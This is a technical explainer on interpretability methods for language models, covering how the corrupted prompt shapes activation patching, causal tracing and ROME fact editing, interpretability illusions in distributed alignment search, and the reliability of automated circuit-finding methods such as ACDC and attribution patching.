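The corrupted prompt determines which components patching can find, so researchers should choose it based on what they want to trace. These variations on the IOI prompt are adapted from Heimersheim and Nanda. The clean prompt has the names in the order Mary, John, John.

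| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| John, Mary, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, but not its position |
| Mary, John, Mary | Which name is the indirect object, and its position |
| Mary, John, Alice | Whether any name is repeated |
| Alice, Bob, Charlie | All the names, and whether any is repeated |

The choice of corrupted prompt can remove a whole class of heads from the results. When the corrupted prompt has three unrelated names, noising ranks Induction head 5.5 second. When the two names were swapped instead, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that none of the four Induction heads made the top 26, presumably because both prompts still contain a repeated name. Noising and denoising rank heads similarly on the swapped prompts, but both lists omit the Induction heads.

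According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the narrow changes that suit exploration also help by making denoising more sensitive, as it usually needs to be, and noising less sensitive. Trying several narrow changes reduces the risk of missing a class of heads. Confirming a circuit still calls for a broad change, such as using three unrelated names.

Noising is the better first choice for finding the steps of a serial mechanism, and denoising for finding components that can substitute for each other. Running both takes two patched runs per component, plus two unpatched runs shared by all components, and also gives the interaction. If noising has a large effect and denoising has almost none, the component probably depends on others, and denoising it together with the suspected partners can test that. If denoising has the larger effect, something may be compensating for the component in the clean run.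 Ablating the component and then noising the others again can show which of them have become more important.

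## Locating a fact and then editing it

Researchers have also used patching to investigate where a language model stores a fact, such as which city the Space Needle is in. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, concluded that the middle MLP layers store such facts. To confirm this, they changed the weights of one of these layers, and the model's answer changed too. Later experiments mostly support their account of where the model recalls facts, but also show that it poorly predicts where an edit will work.

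### Tracing a fact

Meng and colleagues' technique, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. They made the corrupted run by keeping the prompt the same and adding random noise to the embeddings of the tokens that name the subject. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, because weaker noise did too little damage for them to measure a recovery.

They used 1,000 prompts, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", that the 48-layer GPT-2 XL completed correctly. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. They then restored the clean residual stream at one token and one layer at a time. Restoring it in late layers at the end of the prompt helped, as expected, since the model produces its answer there. Surprisingly, restoring it in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also helped. At layer 15, this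 raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

The stream at layer 15 includes the output of every earlier component, so this result doesn't show which of them matter. Restoring the output of a single MLP or attention layer had almost no effect. Meng and colleagues therefore restored ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, MLP layers recovered up to 6.6 points and attention layers only 1.6.

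They also restored the stream while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the stream at the lowest layers then no longer helped, but restoring it at higher layers still did. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values instead did not have this effect. This is good evidence that information about the subject has to pass through the middle MLP layers before the model can use it.

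Meng and colleagues proposed that these layers take in the subject's name and output facts about the subject, which attention heads later copy to the end of the prompt. Some prompts don't fit the average pattern. In a prompt about the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, the decisive token was in "Mitsubishi", and "Electric" hardly mattered.

### Writing in a new fact

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats an MLP layer's second weight matrix W as a lookup table. The matrix receives a vector k, called a key, that represents the subject, and returns Wk, which represents facts about it. (These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention heads.) To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME works as follows:

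1. Average the key over several short texts that end in the subject's name. Call the result k*.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output v* that makes the model predict "Paris", while keeping its predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to the original ones.
3. Replace W with a matrix W′ that returns v* for the key k*.

The new matrix is

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

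Multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. The matrix C summarises the keys the layer receives on ordinary text, and including it keeps changes to other lookups small.

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the false answer was more probable than the true one on essentially all the edited prompts and on 96.4% of paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, which the edit should not affect, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit.

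Meng and colleagues then tried editing at different layers and tokens. Edits made at the last subject token in the middle layers carried over best to paraphrases, peaking at layer 18. They took this match with the tracing results as evidence that they knew where and how the model stores facts.

### How the peak depends on the method

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of matched prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". When they corrupted the prompt with noise, restoring MLP layers at the last subject token gave a clear peak around layer 16. When they instead swapped in the other subject's name, the peak was hard to see. The peak with noise was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together.

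They suspect that noise puts the model in a state it never encountered in training, and they found some evidence for this in the IOI circuit. On clean prompts, the Name Movers gave 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise added to the second "John", these heads split their attention between the two names, 0.26 to 0.21. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads' values recovered the whole logit difference when the prompt was corrupted by swapping a name, but only about half of it when the prompt was corrupted with noise.

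Noise doesn't always exaggerate a peak, however. When GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, did addition and subtraction, replacing the numbers gave peaks up to four times as sharp as adding noise did. Zhang and Nanda don't claim that the peak for facts is an illusion.

The choice of measure also affects which token looks important. The table gives the total effect at the last subject token divided by the total effect at the middle subject tokens.

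| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Matched name | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When the corruption is noise and the metric is logit difference, the last subject token no longer has the largest effect. Zhang and Nanda recommend logit difference, partly because probability can hide components that work against the right answer. If the corruption has already lowered the answer's probability almost to zero, these components can't lower it much further.

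Restoring several layers together also raises the peak. The joint peak was 1.40 times the sum of the layers' separate effects for three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Restoring neighbouring layers together may keep corrupted information from re-entering between them, or the layers may jointly do something that none can do alone. In either case, the result applies to the group of layers. ROME edits only one layer, and the tracing gave little reason to pick that layer over its neighbours.

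### Testing the link fact by fact

Meng and colleagues compared tracing effects and editing success averaged across facts. Both averages can be highest in the middle layers even if the facts with the strongest tracing effects at a layer are no easier to edit there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, therefore tested whether the two were linked for individual facts.

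They chose 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly. At each layer, they measured how much of the lost probability came back when they restored five neighbouring MLP layers, and kept the highest value across the tokens. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine of the 28 layers, one at a time, and calculated

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. A score of 1 means that the edited model is certain of it.

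In GPT-J, a stronger tracing effect generally did not go with a higher rewrite score, which is evidence against the idea that a fact is easiest to replace where tracing locates it. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME edits by default, and close to zero at most other layers. ROME could still change many facts at layer 6 even though tracing located them in layers 1–3 or 16–20.

The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in the rewrite score, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. Much of that variance probably comes from failures at the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 96% at every other layer tested. Scores so close to the maximum also left little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also found no relationship between tracing effects and edit success when they scored edits on paraphrases and on similar subjects,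 and when they used GPT-2 XL.

They also tried changing the editing problem to match more closely what tracing measures. The table uses their example, "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in".

| Editing problem | Prompt | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | Unchanged | Make "Sweden" more probable |
| Tracing reversal | Unchanged | Produce the answer the model gives when the subject is noisy |
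| Fact erasure | Unchanged | Make "Spain" less probable |
| Fact amplification | Unchanged | Make "Spain" more probable |
| Fact forcing | Noise on the subject | Make "Spain" more probable |

They tested each problem with ROME, its successor MEMIT (which spreads an edit over several layers), and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. On average, the choice of layer now explained 58.5% of the variance, leaving far more that tracing could have explained, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. The clearest positive relationship was for fact forcing with fine-tuning, at about 3 points. Fact forcing is the variant most like tracing, since it uses the same noisy input and target answer, but it has little practical use.

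### Why an edit can work somewhere else

Tracing finds where information about the fact passes through the model, but an edit can work anywhere that a change to the weights can change the answer. Suppose that layers 4 to 8 each add 1 to the model's support for "Seattle" and layer 15 adds nothing. Restoring layers 4 to 8 brings back the right answer, while restoring layer 15 has no effect. But an edit that makes layer 15 add 8 to the support for "Paris" will still change the answer, because 8 outweighs the 5 that layers 4 to 8 still add for "Seattle". Likewise, an edit could erase the fact by making layer 15 subtract 5 from the support for "Seattle".

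ROME is well suited to this kind of override. Step 2 searches for any output of the chosen layer that makes the whole model predict "Paris", regardless of what that layer did before. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store any fact. If that is true, a successful edit at one of those layers can't show that the fact was stored there before the edit.

Hase and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to. They find this puzzling because later layers depend on getting the right information from earlier ones, and they leave the question open.

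The tracing is still a sound measurement of how the model recalls a fact, but it was a mistake to use it as evidence for where to edit that fact, which it had not tested. Successful edits are also weak evidence about where the model's original behaviour comes from. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) reports that the best possible edits at random locations can work as well as adjusting the full model, so an edit's success is little or no evidence that its location matters to that behaviour.

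### Replies and retests in newer models

Hase and colleagues defend part of the original account. Tracing drew attention to the last subject token, and ROME works better there on average than at other tokens. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) defends localisation on different grounds, arguing that finding the mechanism first makes editing and removing knowledge more robust. The rewrite score can't test this claim because it measures only whether the model gives the new answer to the edited prompt.

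The early results came from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both now old. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same site, the early-to-middle MLP layers at the last subject token, in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They also found it in LLaDA and Dream, two diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens instead of predicting the next one. Park and Jo kept the noise, the probability measure and the groups of ten layers, so the concerns about those choices also apply to their tracing. But in the diffusion models, they also zero-ablated the MLP layers in groups of ten and calculated gradient-based scores. Both methods ranked the layers much as tracing did, with correlations of at least 0.90.

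The link with editing was less consistent. Across layers, the average tracing effect and the average success of edits had a rank correlation of 0.98 in LLaDA but 0.33 in Dream. The LLaDA result doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, because layer averages can correlate even if tracing can't pick the best layer for an individual fact.

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) suggest there is usually little need to pick a separate layer for each fact. They edited GPT-2 XL, LLaMA2-7B and Gemma3-12B at every layer and found that the best single layer for a whole dataset usually did almost as well as each fact's own best layer. The gap was largest on WikiBio, a dataset of biographical text. The table gives the edit accuracy on WikiBio.

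| Model | Each fact's best layer | Best fixed layer | Layer chosen by tracing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.890 | 0.826 | 0.689 |
| Gemma3-12B | 0.930 | 0.854 | 0.682 |

Tracing still chose better layers than random selection did. Datta and colleagues propose choosing the layer by gradients instead. For each layer, they calculate one gradient for the old answer and one for the new answer, take their dot product, and add up the results over many facts. Unlike tracing, this score depends on the answer the edit is meant to produce. In GPT-2 XL, choosing layers this way improved their overall measure of editing quality by an average of only 1.9% over tracing, though the gains were larger in Gemma.

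The layer that tracing identifies can also depend on the prompt's wording. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing located the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", at layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and at layer 20 for a third phrasing. An edit has to change the answer for all three phrasings.

Some researchers still use tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), for example, does this for Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo2. Park and Jo instead tried edits at a range of layers in each model and chose those where the edits worked best.

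## Patching a single direction in activation space

Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact can succeed in a layer where tracing finds no sign of it. Patching only part of a component's activation helps explain why, but this method can also fail in its own way.

Researchers patch parts of activations because a component can carry several signals at once. The S-Inhibition heads, for example, send both a name signal and a position signal. Many researchers believe that models represent such features as directions in activation space, and that how far an activation extends along a direction gives the feature's value. A direction can involve many neurons, in which case patching single neurons won't isolate it.

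Let v be a vector of length 1, b the activation in the run being patched, and a the activation on the other prompt. Patching along v gives

b_patched = b + (v · a − v · b) v

The result matches a along v and matches b in every perpendicular direction.

There are infinitely many directions to try, so researchers search by optimisation. In distributed alignment search (DAS), the researcher proposes a variable that the model may compute, such as whether the repeated name came first or second, and uses it to predict the model's answer after each patch. DAS keeps the model's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the direction until patching along it produces those answers. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of patches after which the model gives the predicted answer.

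DAS selects a direction only by its effect on the output. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching a direction can have the predicted effect even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. They call this an interpretability illusion.

### How the wrong direction can work

A patch along v changes the output only if the two prompts' activations differ along v and later layers respond to changes along v. In a misleading direction, one component of v differs between the prompts, and a different component affects the later layers.

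Suppose a component's activation is (1, 0) on one prompt and (−1, 0) on another, and the output depends only on the second coordinate. The first coordinate differs between the prompts but is disconnected from the output. The second can affect the output but is dormant, because it is 0 on both prompts. The component therefore does not contribute to the difference between the model's answers.

Now take v = (1, 1)/√2 and patch from the second prompt into the first:

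v · a = −1/√2 and v · b = 1/√2

b_patched = (1, 0) − √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, −1)

The second coordinate has changed from 0 to −1, so the output changes. The patch added half of the difference in the first coordinate to the second. Patching either coordinate alone, or the whole activation, would not have changed the output.

Optimisation favours this mixture. If v lies at an angle α to the first axis, patching along v changes the second coordinate by −2 cos α sin α. The magnitude of this change is greatest at 45°, where v has equal components along the two axes.

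Many such mixtures are possible in MLP layers. In GPT-2 small, an MLP layer's hidden activation has 3,072 numbers, and the output matrix W_out converts them into the 768 numbers that the layer adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the activation therefore have no effect on the layer's output. They form the nullspace of W_out, and the dimensions perpendicular to them form its row space.

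Suppose one head writes a feature to the residual stream and a later head reads it. An MLP layer between them also receives the feature, so the layer's activation will probably vary with the feature, partly in the nullspace of W_out. W_out can also write in the direction that the later head reads. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect a misleading direction in most MLP layers between two communicating components.

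### A direction in the wrong layer

Makelov and colleagues tested this on the MLP in layer 8 (counting from 0) of GPT-2 small, which comes between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution to IOI from this MLP. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for a direction that carried the position signal, first in the MLP's hidden activation and then in the residual stream after layer 8. Each patch came from a prompt with the first two names in the opposite order, so a successful patch would make the model answer "John" instead of "Mary".

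In the table, a fall of more than 100% means that the model on average came to prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | Average fall in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction found in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its nullspace part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction found in the stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
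| Its part within the Name Movers' query weights | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The rest of it | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching the MLP direction nearly halved the logit difference, although patching the whole MLP slightly increased it. Patching only the nullspace part had no effect, but removing that part from the direction eliminated most of the direction's effect. The prompts differed much more along the nullspace part than along the row-space part, as in the two-coordinate example.

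Makelov and colleagues propose these comparisons as tests. A researcher splits the direction into its two parts, patches along the row-space part alone, and checks whether the effect remains. The researcher then measures how much activations vary across prompts along each part to see whether the row-space part is dormant. Makelov and colleagues also recommend searching in the residual stream, because no earlier component can bypass it at a given position.

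The residual stream direction passed the tests. No part of the residual stream is in the nullspace of every later component, so the researchers used the Name Movers' query weights to define the part that mattered for this task. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most shifts the Name Movers' attention between the names, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The S-Inhibition heads also write along the residual stream direction, as expected from the published circuit.

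The test prompts used new names, objects, places and sentence patterns, so overfitting doesn't explain the MLP result. The result was also not limited to single directions. Patching 100 dimensions of the MLP lowered the logit difference by 62%, but patching the nullspace and row-space parts separately lowered it by only 17%.

In another control, they trained DAS on an MLP with random weights and added the resulting change to the real layer's output. The direction DAS found lowered the logit difference even more than the original direction did. The layer's position between the two groups of heads was evidently enough for DAS to succeed, regardless of what the layer had learned.

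### The connection to rank-one edits

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern with facts in GPT-2 XL. DAS found directions in MLP layers that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the nullspace part of these directions, and patching the whole layer had almost no effect.

They then compared these patches with ROME's edits. A rank-one edit changes W_out to W_out + abᵀ, where a and b are now vectors that define the edit. On an activation x, the edit adds

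(b · x) a

to the layer's output. Patching along v from an activation x′ adds

(v · x′ − v · x) W_out v

Both add a fixed vector, scaled by a measurement of the activation along one direction. Because v has length 1, a patch usually can't match the size of an edit. The researchers therefore let v have any length and used zero in place of x′:

x_new = x − (v · x) v

In layers 20 to 35, they could choose v so that this intervention closely matched ROME's edits. When they removed the nullspace part of v, every rewrite score fell below 0.001. So an edit can work by connecting the output to variation that W_out previously ignored, which would explain why editing success doesn't depend on where tracing locates the fact. Conversely, they proved that for every patch along one direction, there is a rank-one edit with the same effect on the layer's output at that token.

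### The reply from the developers of DAS

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about how a network distributes information across its neurons. They object to both the definition and the evidence.

By definition, a direction looks suspicious if its effect depends on its nullspace part. Wu and colleagues reply that earlier layers also make activations vary in directions that have no effect on the next layer. Ordinary patching of a whole component copies this variation too. We should therefore expect a large nullspace part even in a direction that the model uses.

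They illustrate this with a toy network that Makelov and colleagues built. On an input x, its three hidden units are (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The third unit carries the signal. But patching from another input along (1, 1, 0)/√2, a mixture of the disconnected first unit and the dormant second one, also changes the output to that input's value.

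Wu and colleagues applied the row-space test to the third unit, the direction that Makelov and colleagues considered genuine. The row-space part of (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along it from an input of 5 into an input of 1 gave an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remained, so the direction failed the test.

This result depends on leaving the shorter vector at its reduced length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss of effect larger, but it removes the loss. With rescaling, the hidden units become (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5.

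However, the objection still applies in a different form, because the misleading direction also passes the rescaled test. This network's output depends on only one combination of the hidden units, so both directions have the same row-space part after rescaling. The test is more informative in layer 8 of GPT-2 small, where W_out has many output dimensions and the row-space part is nearly dormant.

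Researchers also disagree about which description of a network to prefer. In the two-coordinate example, one could say that the component contains two routes, (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. On the first prompt, their contributions to the second coordinate, +½ and −½, cancel. The patch reverses only the first route's contribution, so the total becomes −½ − ½ = −1. Under this description, the patch reveals a route that already existed.

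Makelov and colleagues accept that this description is possible, and that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the misleading direction look genuine. They argue that nearly exact cancellation is probably uncommon, and that it's unlikely that every MLP layer between two communicating heads takes part in the task. The random-weight control is better evidence, because an untrained layer can't have learned two routes that cancel. Wu and colleagues could still call the direction latent causal structure, since it offers a way to change the output. But including this MLP in the IOI circuit would misdescribe how the model normally does the task.

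### What the IOI scores show

Wu and colleagues also think the evidence for illusions in real models is weak. When they repeated the IOI search, they found an IIA of 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream, close to the original results. They interpret the 4% in the MLP as a failure to find any relevant structure.

They argue that the fall in logit difference exaggerates the effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25%, the logit difference falls by about half but the answer stays the same. GPT-2 small is much more confident than that on these prompts, though. Its average logit difference was about 3.3, so a fall of 46.7% would cut the odds in favour of the right name from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1.

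Another of their experiments shows that a low IIA doesn't rule out a real contribution. They fitted a direction to each attention head in layer 8 separately, and every head scored 0%, including S-Inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. But when they fitted a direction to the layer's heads together, leaving out either 8.6 or 8.10 caused the largest drops. IIA counts only changed answers, so a component that supplies part of a signal can score zero. Still, a researcher who compared IIA across locations would have chosen the residual stream over the MLP.

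IIA also depends on how the researcher samples the patches. Asiaee (2026) notes in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* that swapping each proposed variable with probability 0.1 tests a weaker claim than swapping each with probability 0.5.

The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Such a direction supports only the trivial hypothesis that the patched model returns the other prompt's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts. This criticism doesn't apply to the IOI experiment, which used separate test prompts, or to the comparison with ROME, which started from ROME's edits rather than from directions found by DAS.

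### Activations that the model never produces

In the two-coordinate example, the patched activation (0, −1) never occurs in an ordinary run, because the second coordinate is always 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) treats this as one case of a wider problem.

Even replacing one natural value with another can produce an unnatural combination of values. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that, with enough patches, patching produces such combinations for nearly every shape except a box aligned with the axes.

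They also measured it for three common interventions: DAS, adding the average difference between two classes, and replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions. All three moved the distribution of activations beyond the variation between natural samples. This shift doesn't necessarily make an experiment's conclusions wrong. A change in the nullspace, for instance, doesn't affect a claim about the layer's output. The shift becomes a problem when it activates a pathway that stays inactive on natural inputs.

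Grant and colleagues construct an example with four inputs, h₁ to h₄, and three units:

u₁ = ReLU(0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5)

u₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 0.5)

u₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The network chooses class A if the sum of the units is positive. The researchers shift the class B activations by the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

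| Activation | h | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, case 1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| A, case 2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B, case 1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, case 1, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, case 2, shifted | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Both shifted activations switch to class A, but case 1 switches only because of u₃, which is zero on every natural activation. The two switches are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that the network separates the classes along this direction.

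As a check, Grant and colleagues move the patched activation to the nearest weighted average of natural class A activations, and the switch disappears. In this example, however, the nearest average is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network doesn't assign to class A either, so the check could also reject a sound intervention. They also suggest looking for units that are active only after the patch, which identifies u₃ directly.

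A patch can also have effects that the researcher's test prompts don't reveal. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a separate context value to the network. With the shifted case 1 activation, the network still outputs class A when the context value is below 0.75, but outputs class C when it is higher. Without the patch, the network would not output class C at any context value below 1. They therefore recommend testing patches in varied contexts and reporting how far the activations have moved outside the nullspace.

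To keep the activations patched by DAS closer to the natural range, Grant and colleagues penalize their distance from an average of natural activations that have the intended variable values. On a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering IIA. In a synthetic task, training on a version of this penalty alone reduced the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, with IIA above 99% in both cases. The resulting directions also transferred better to a related task. Reducing the distance makes hidden routes less likely but can't rule them out, as they acknowledge.

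### Maps that can match almost any algorithm

DAS assumes that each variable occupies a direction or a flat subspace. Some features may not be encoded this way, which is a reason to allow more flexible searches. But *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that an unrestricted search can succeed on almost any network.

They study causal abstraction, the theory behind DAS. An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. An alignment map φ defines this correspondence by converting a layer's activation into new coordinates, some of which represent the algorithm's variables. To intervene on one variable, the researcher applies φ, replaces that variable's coordinates, and applies the inverse of φ to convert the result back into an activation.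 In DAS, φ is a rotation.

Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. These are roughly that different inputs give different hidden activations and that the later layers can produce every output. The hidden activation then contains all the information about the input, and φ can do the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

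In experiments by Sutter and colleagues, flexible maps reached 100% IIA on IOI in randomly initialised language models. Such maps also matched the IOI algorithm to the smallest Pythia models, which can't do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map does reveal something about what the model has learned. But allowing any map makes the result meaningless, researchers who require linear maps may miss real features, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

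Requiring linear maps avoids this general result, but it doesn't prevent the illusion in layer 8, where DAS searched for only a single direction. Repeating the search on a randomly initialised network or layer is a useful control for both problems. If the search does as well there, its success on the trained one isn't evidence of what training produced.

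## Automated and gradient-based search, tested on known circuits

ACDC searches for a whole circuit by patching a model's edges one at a time. Faster methods use gradients to estimate the effects of patching. These gradient methods repeat some of patching's errors and add others. Testing them is hard because the networks whose circuits researchers know for certain are often ones where patching works unusually well.

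### ACDC's pruning loop

Conmy and colleagues start with a graph H that contains every edge of the full model G. ACDC takes the nodes in order from the output back to the input. For each edge w → v that enters a node v, it does the following:

1. Run the clean prompt, but give w → v and every edge deleted so far the values they have on the corrupted prompt.
2. Measure how far the predictions are from the full model's, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
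3. Delete the edge permanently if KL(G‖H without w → v) − KL(G‖H) < τ, where τ is a threshold that the researcher sets. Otherwise, put the edge back.

Step 3 limits how much divergence each deletion can add, but not the total. With τ = 0.001, it would allow a thousand deletions that each add 0.0009, for a total of 0.9. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which deletes an edge only if the total divergence stays below τ.

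ACDC's result also depends on the order in which it tests components. In the OR circuit, where either A or B is enough, deleting A has no effect while B remains. If ACDC tests A first, it therefore removes A and has to keep B, and testing B first would leave only A. By default, it tests later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. In the IOI circuit, it would therefore test six of the eight backup heads while all three Name Movers were still connected to the output, and would probably discard most of those backup heads.

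On the greater-than task, ACDC kept 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. On two small transformers built from known programs, it did poorly when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero when they were zeros. One likely reason is that swapping prompts leaves shared information, such as token positions, in place. Conmy and colleagues conclude that ACDC is not robust, because its success depended on the choice of prompts and measure.

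### Estimating a patch from a slope

In attribution patching, if L is the logit difference and *a* is a component's activation, the estimated fall in L from noising the component is

(a_clean − a_corrupted) · ∂L/∂a

with the gradient taken on the clean run. The estimate is exact if L changes in a straight line between the two activations.

Edge attribution patching (EAP), which Syed, Rager and Conmy introduced in 2023, scores connections instead. For an edge from u to v, it multiplies the change in u's output by the gradient of L with respect to v's input. This works because u's output is added to the stream that v reads. One backward pass gives the gradients needed to score every edge.

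But a gradient describes only small changes, and patching usually makes a large one. Suppose the output is f(x) = min(x, 1), with x = 2 on the clean prompt and x = 0 on the corrupted one. The true effect is f(2) − f(0) = 1. But f is flat at x = 2, so the gradient is 0 and the estimate is (2 − 0) × 0 = 0. Taking the gradient on the corrupted prompt instead gives a slope of 1 and an estimate of 2, which is too large.

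This failure is called saturation. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) warns that it often produces broken circuits that lack important intermediate nodes.

EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) averages the slope at several points between the two prompts. In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is ½, and ½ × 2 = 1, the true effect. With only a few points, the result is approximate. Five evenly spaced points at x = 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2 have slopes of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which gives an estimate of 0.8.

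The example changes only one activation. The formula in *Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) uses a path between the two inputs, so all the components change together. The score may therefore differ from the effect of patching one component, however many points along the path the researcher uses.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding circuits, recommends EAP-IG as the default method, but EAP-IG can do much worse than ACDC. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared the two on circuits of the same size in models with more than 160 million parameters. EAP-IG's circuits recovered 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99%. The sizes were set by the circuits ACDC found, so EAP-IG might have needed more edges to do well.

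### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues designed AtP* in 2024 to correct two causes of false negatives in attribution patching. The first is saturation in attention. Suppose a head chooses between "Mary" and "John" and scores "Mary" 8 higher. The softmax, which turns scores into attention weights, gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9997. If the corrupted prompt reverses the scores, that weight falls to 0.0003. But the slope at the clean point is only 0.000335, and multiplying it by the change of 16 in the score difference gives a predicted fall of only 0.005.

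AtP* recomputes the softmax exactly with the patched query or key and uses gradients only for the computation that follows. The exact step takes little compute because it reruns one attention calculation and not the rest of the model.

AtP* also deals with effects that nearly cancel. Suppose noising a component would lower the logit difference by 5 directly but raise it by 4 through a later layer, for a net fall of 1. If the gradient overestimates the second effect as 5, the total estimate is 0. To avoid this, AtP* repeats the backward pass once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the estimates. Blocking the later layer in this example gives an estimated fall of 5, so the average can't be zero.

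Other methods also modify the backward pass. GIM, from *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), calculates attention gradients as if the softmax were less sharp. RelP blocks some gradients and lets others pass through unchanged. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tests it as a replacement for integrated gradients.

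### Networks built to have a known circuit

To count a method's errors, researchers need a network whose circuit they know. Tracr provides one by compiling a short program, such as one that reverses a list, into the weights of a transformer. InterpBench instead trains transformers to implement a chosen circuit. The training penalises a network if patching a component inside the circuit has a different effect from changing the matching variable in the program, or if patching a component outside the circuit changes the output. The resulting weights resemble those of an ordinary trained model more closely than Tracr's do.

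Methods can do very well on these networks. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trained a model to recognise circuit edges and tested it on unseen InterpBench networks. The model's median ROC-AUC was 0.946, compared with 0.926 for a control method. The paper calls for tests on larger models that were not built for such tests.

Such tests are needed because compiled networks lack much of what makes patching misleading. Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the interaction effect, the difference between noising and denoising, in the 129 Tracr programs in the InterpBench repository. In 99 programs, the interaction was effectively zero (below 0.00001) for every component and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching changed the output.

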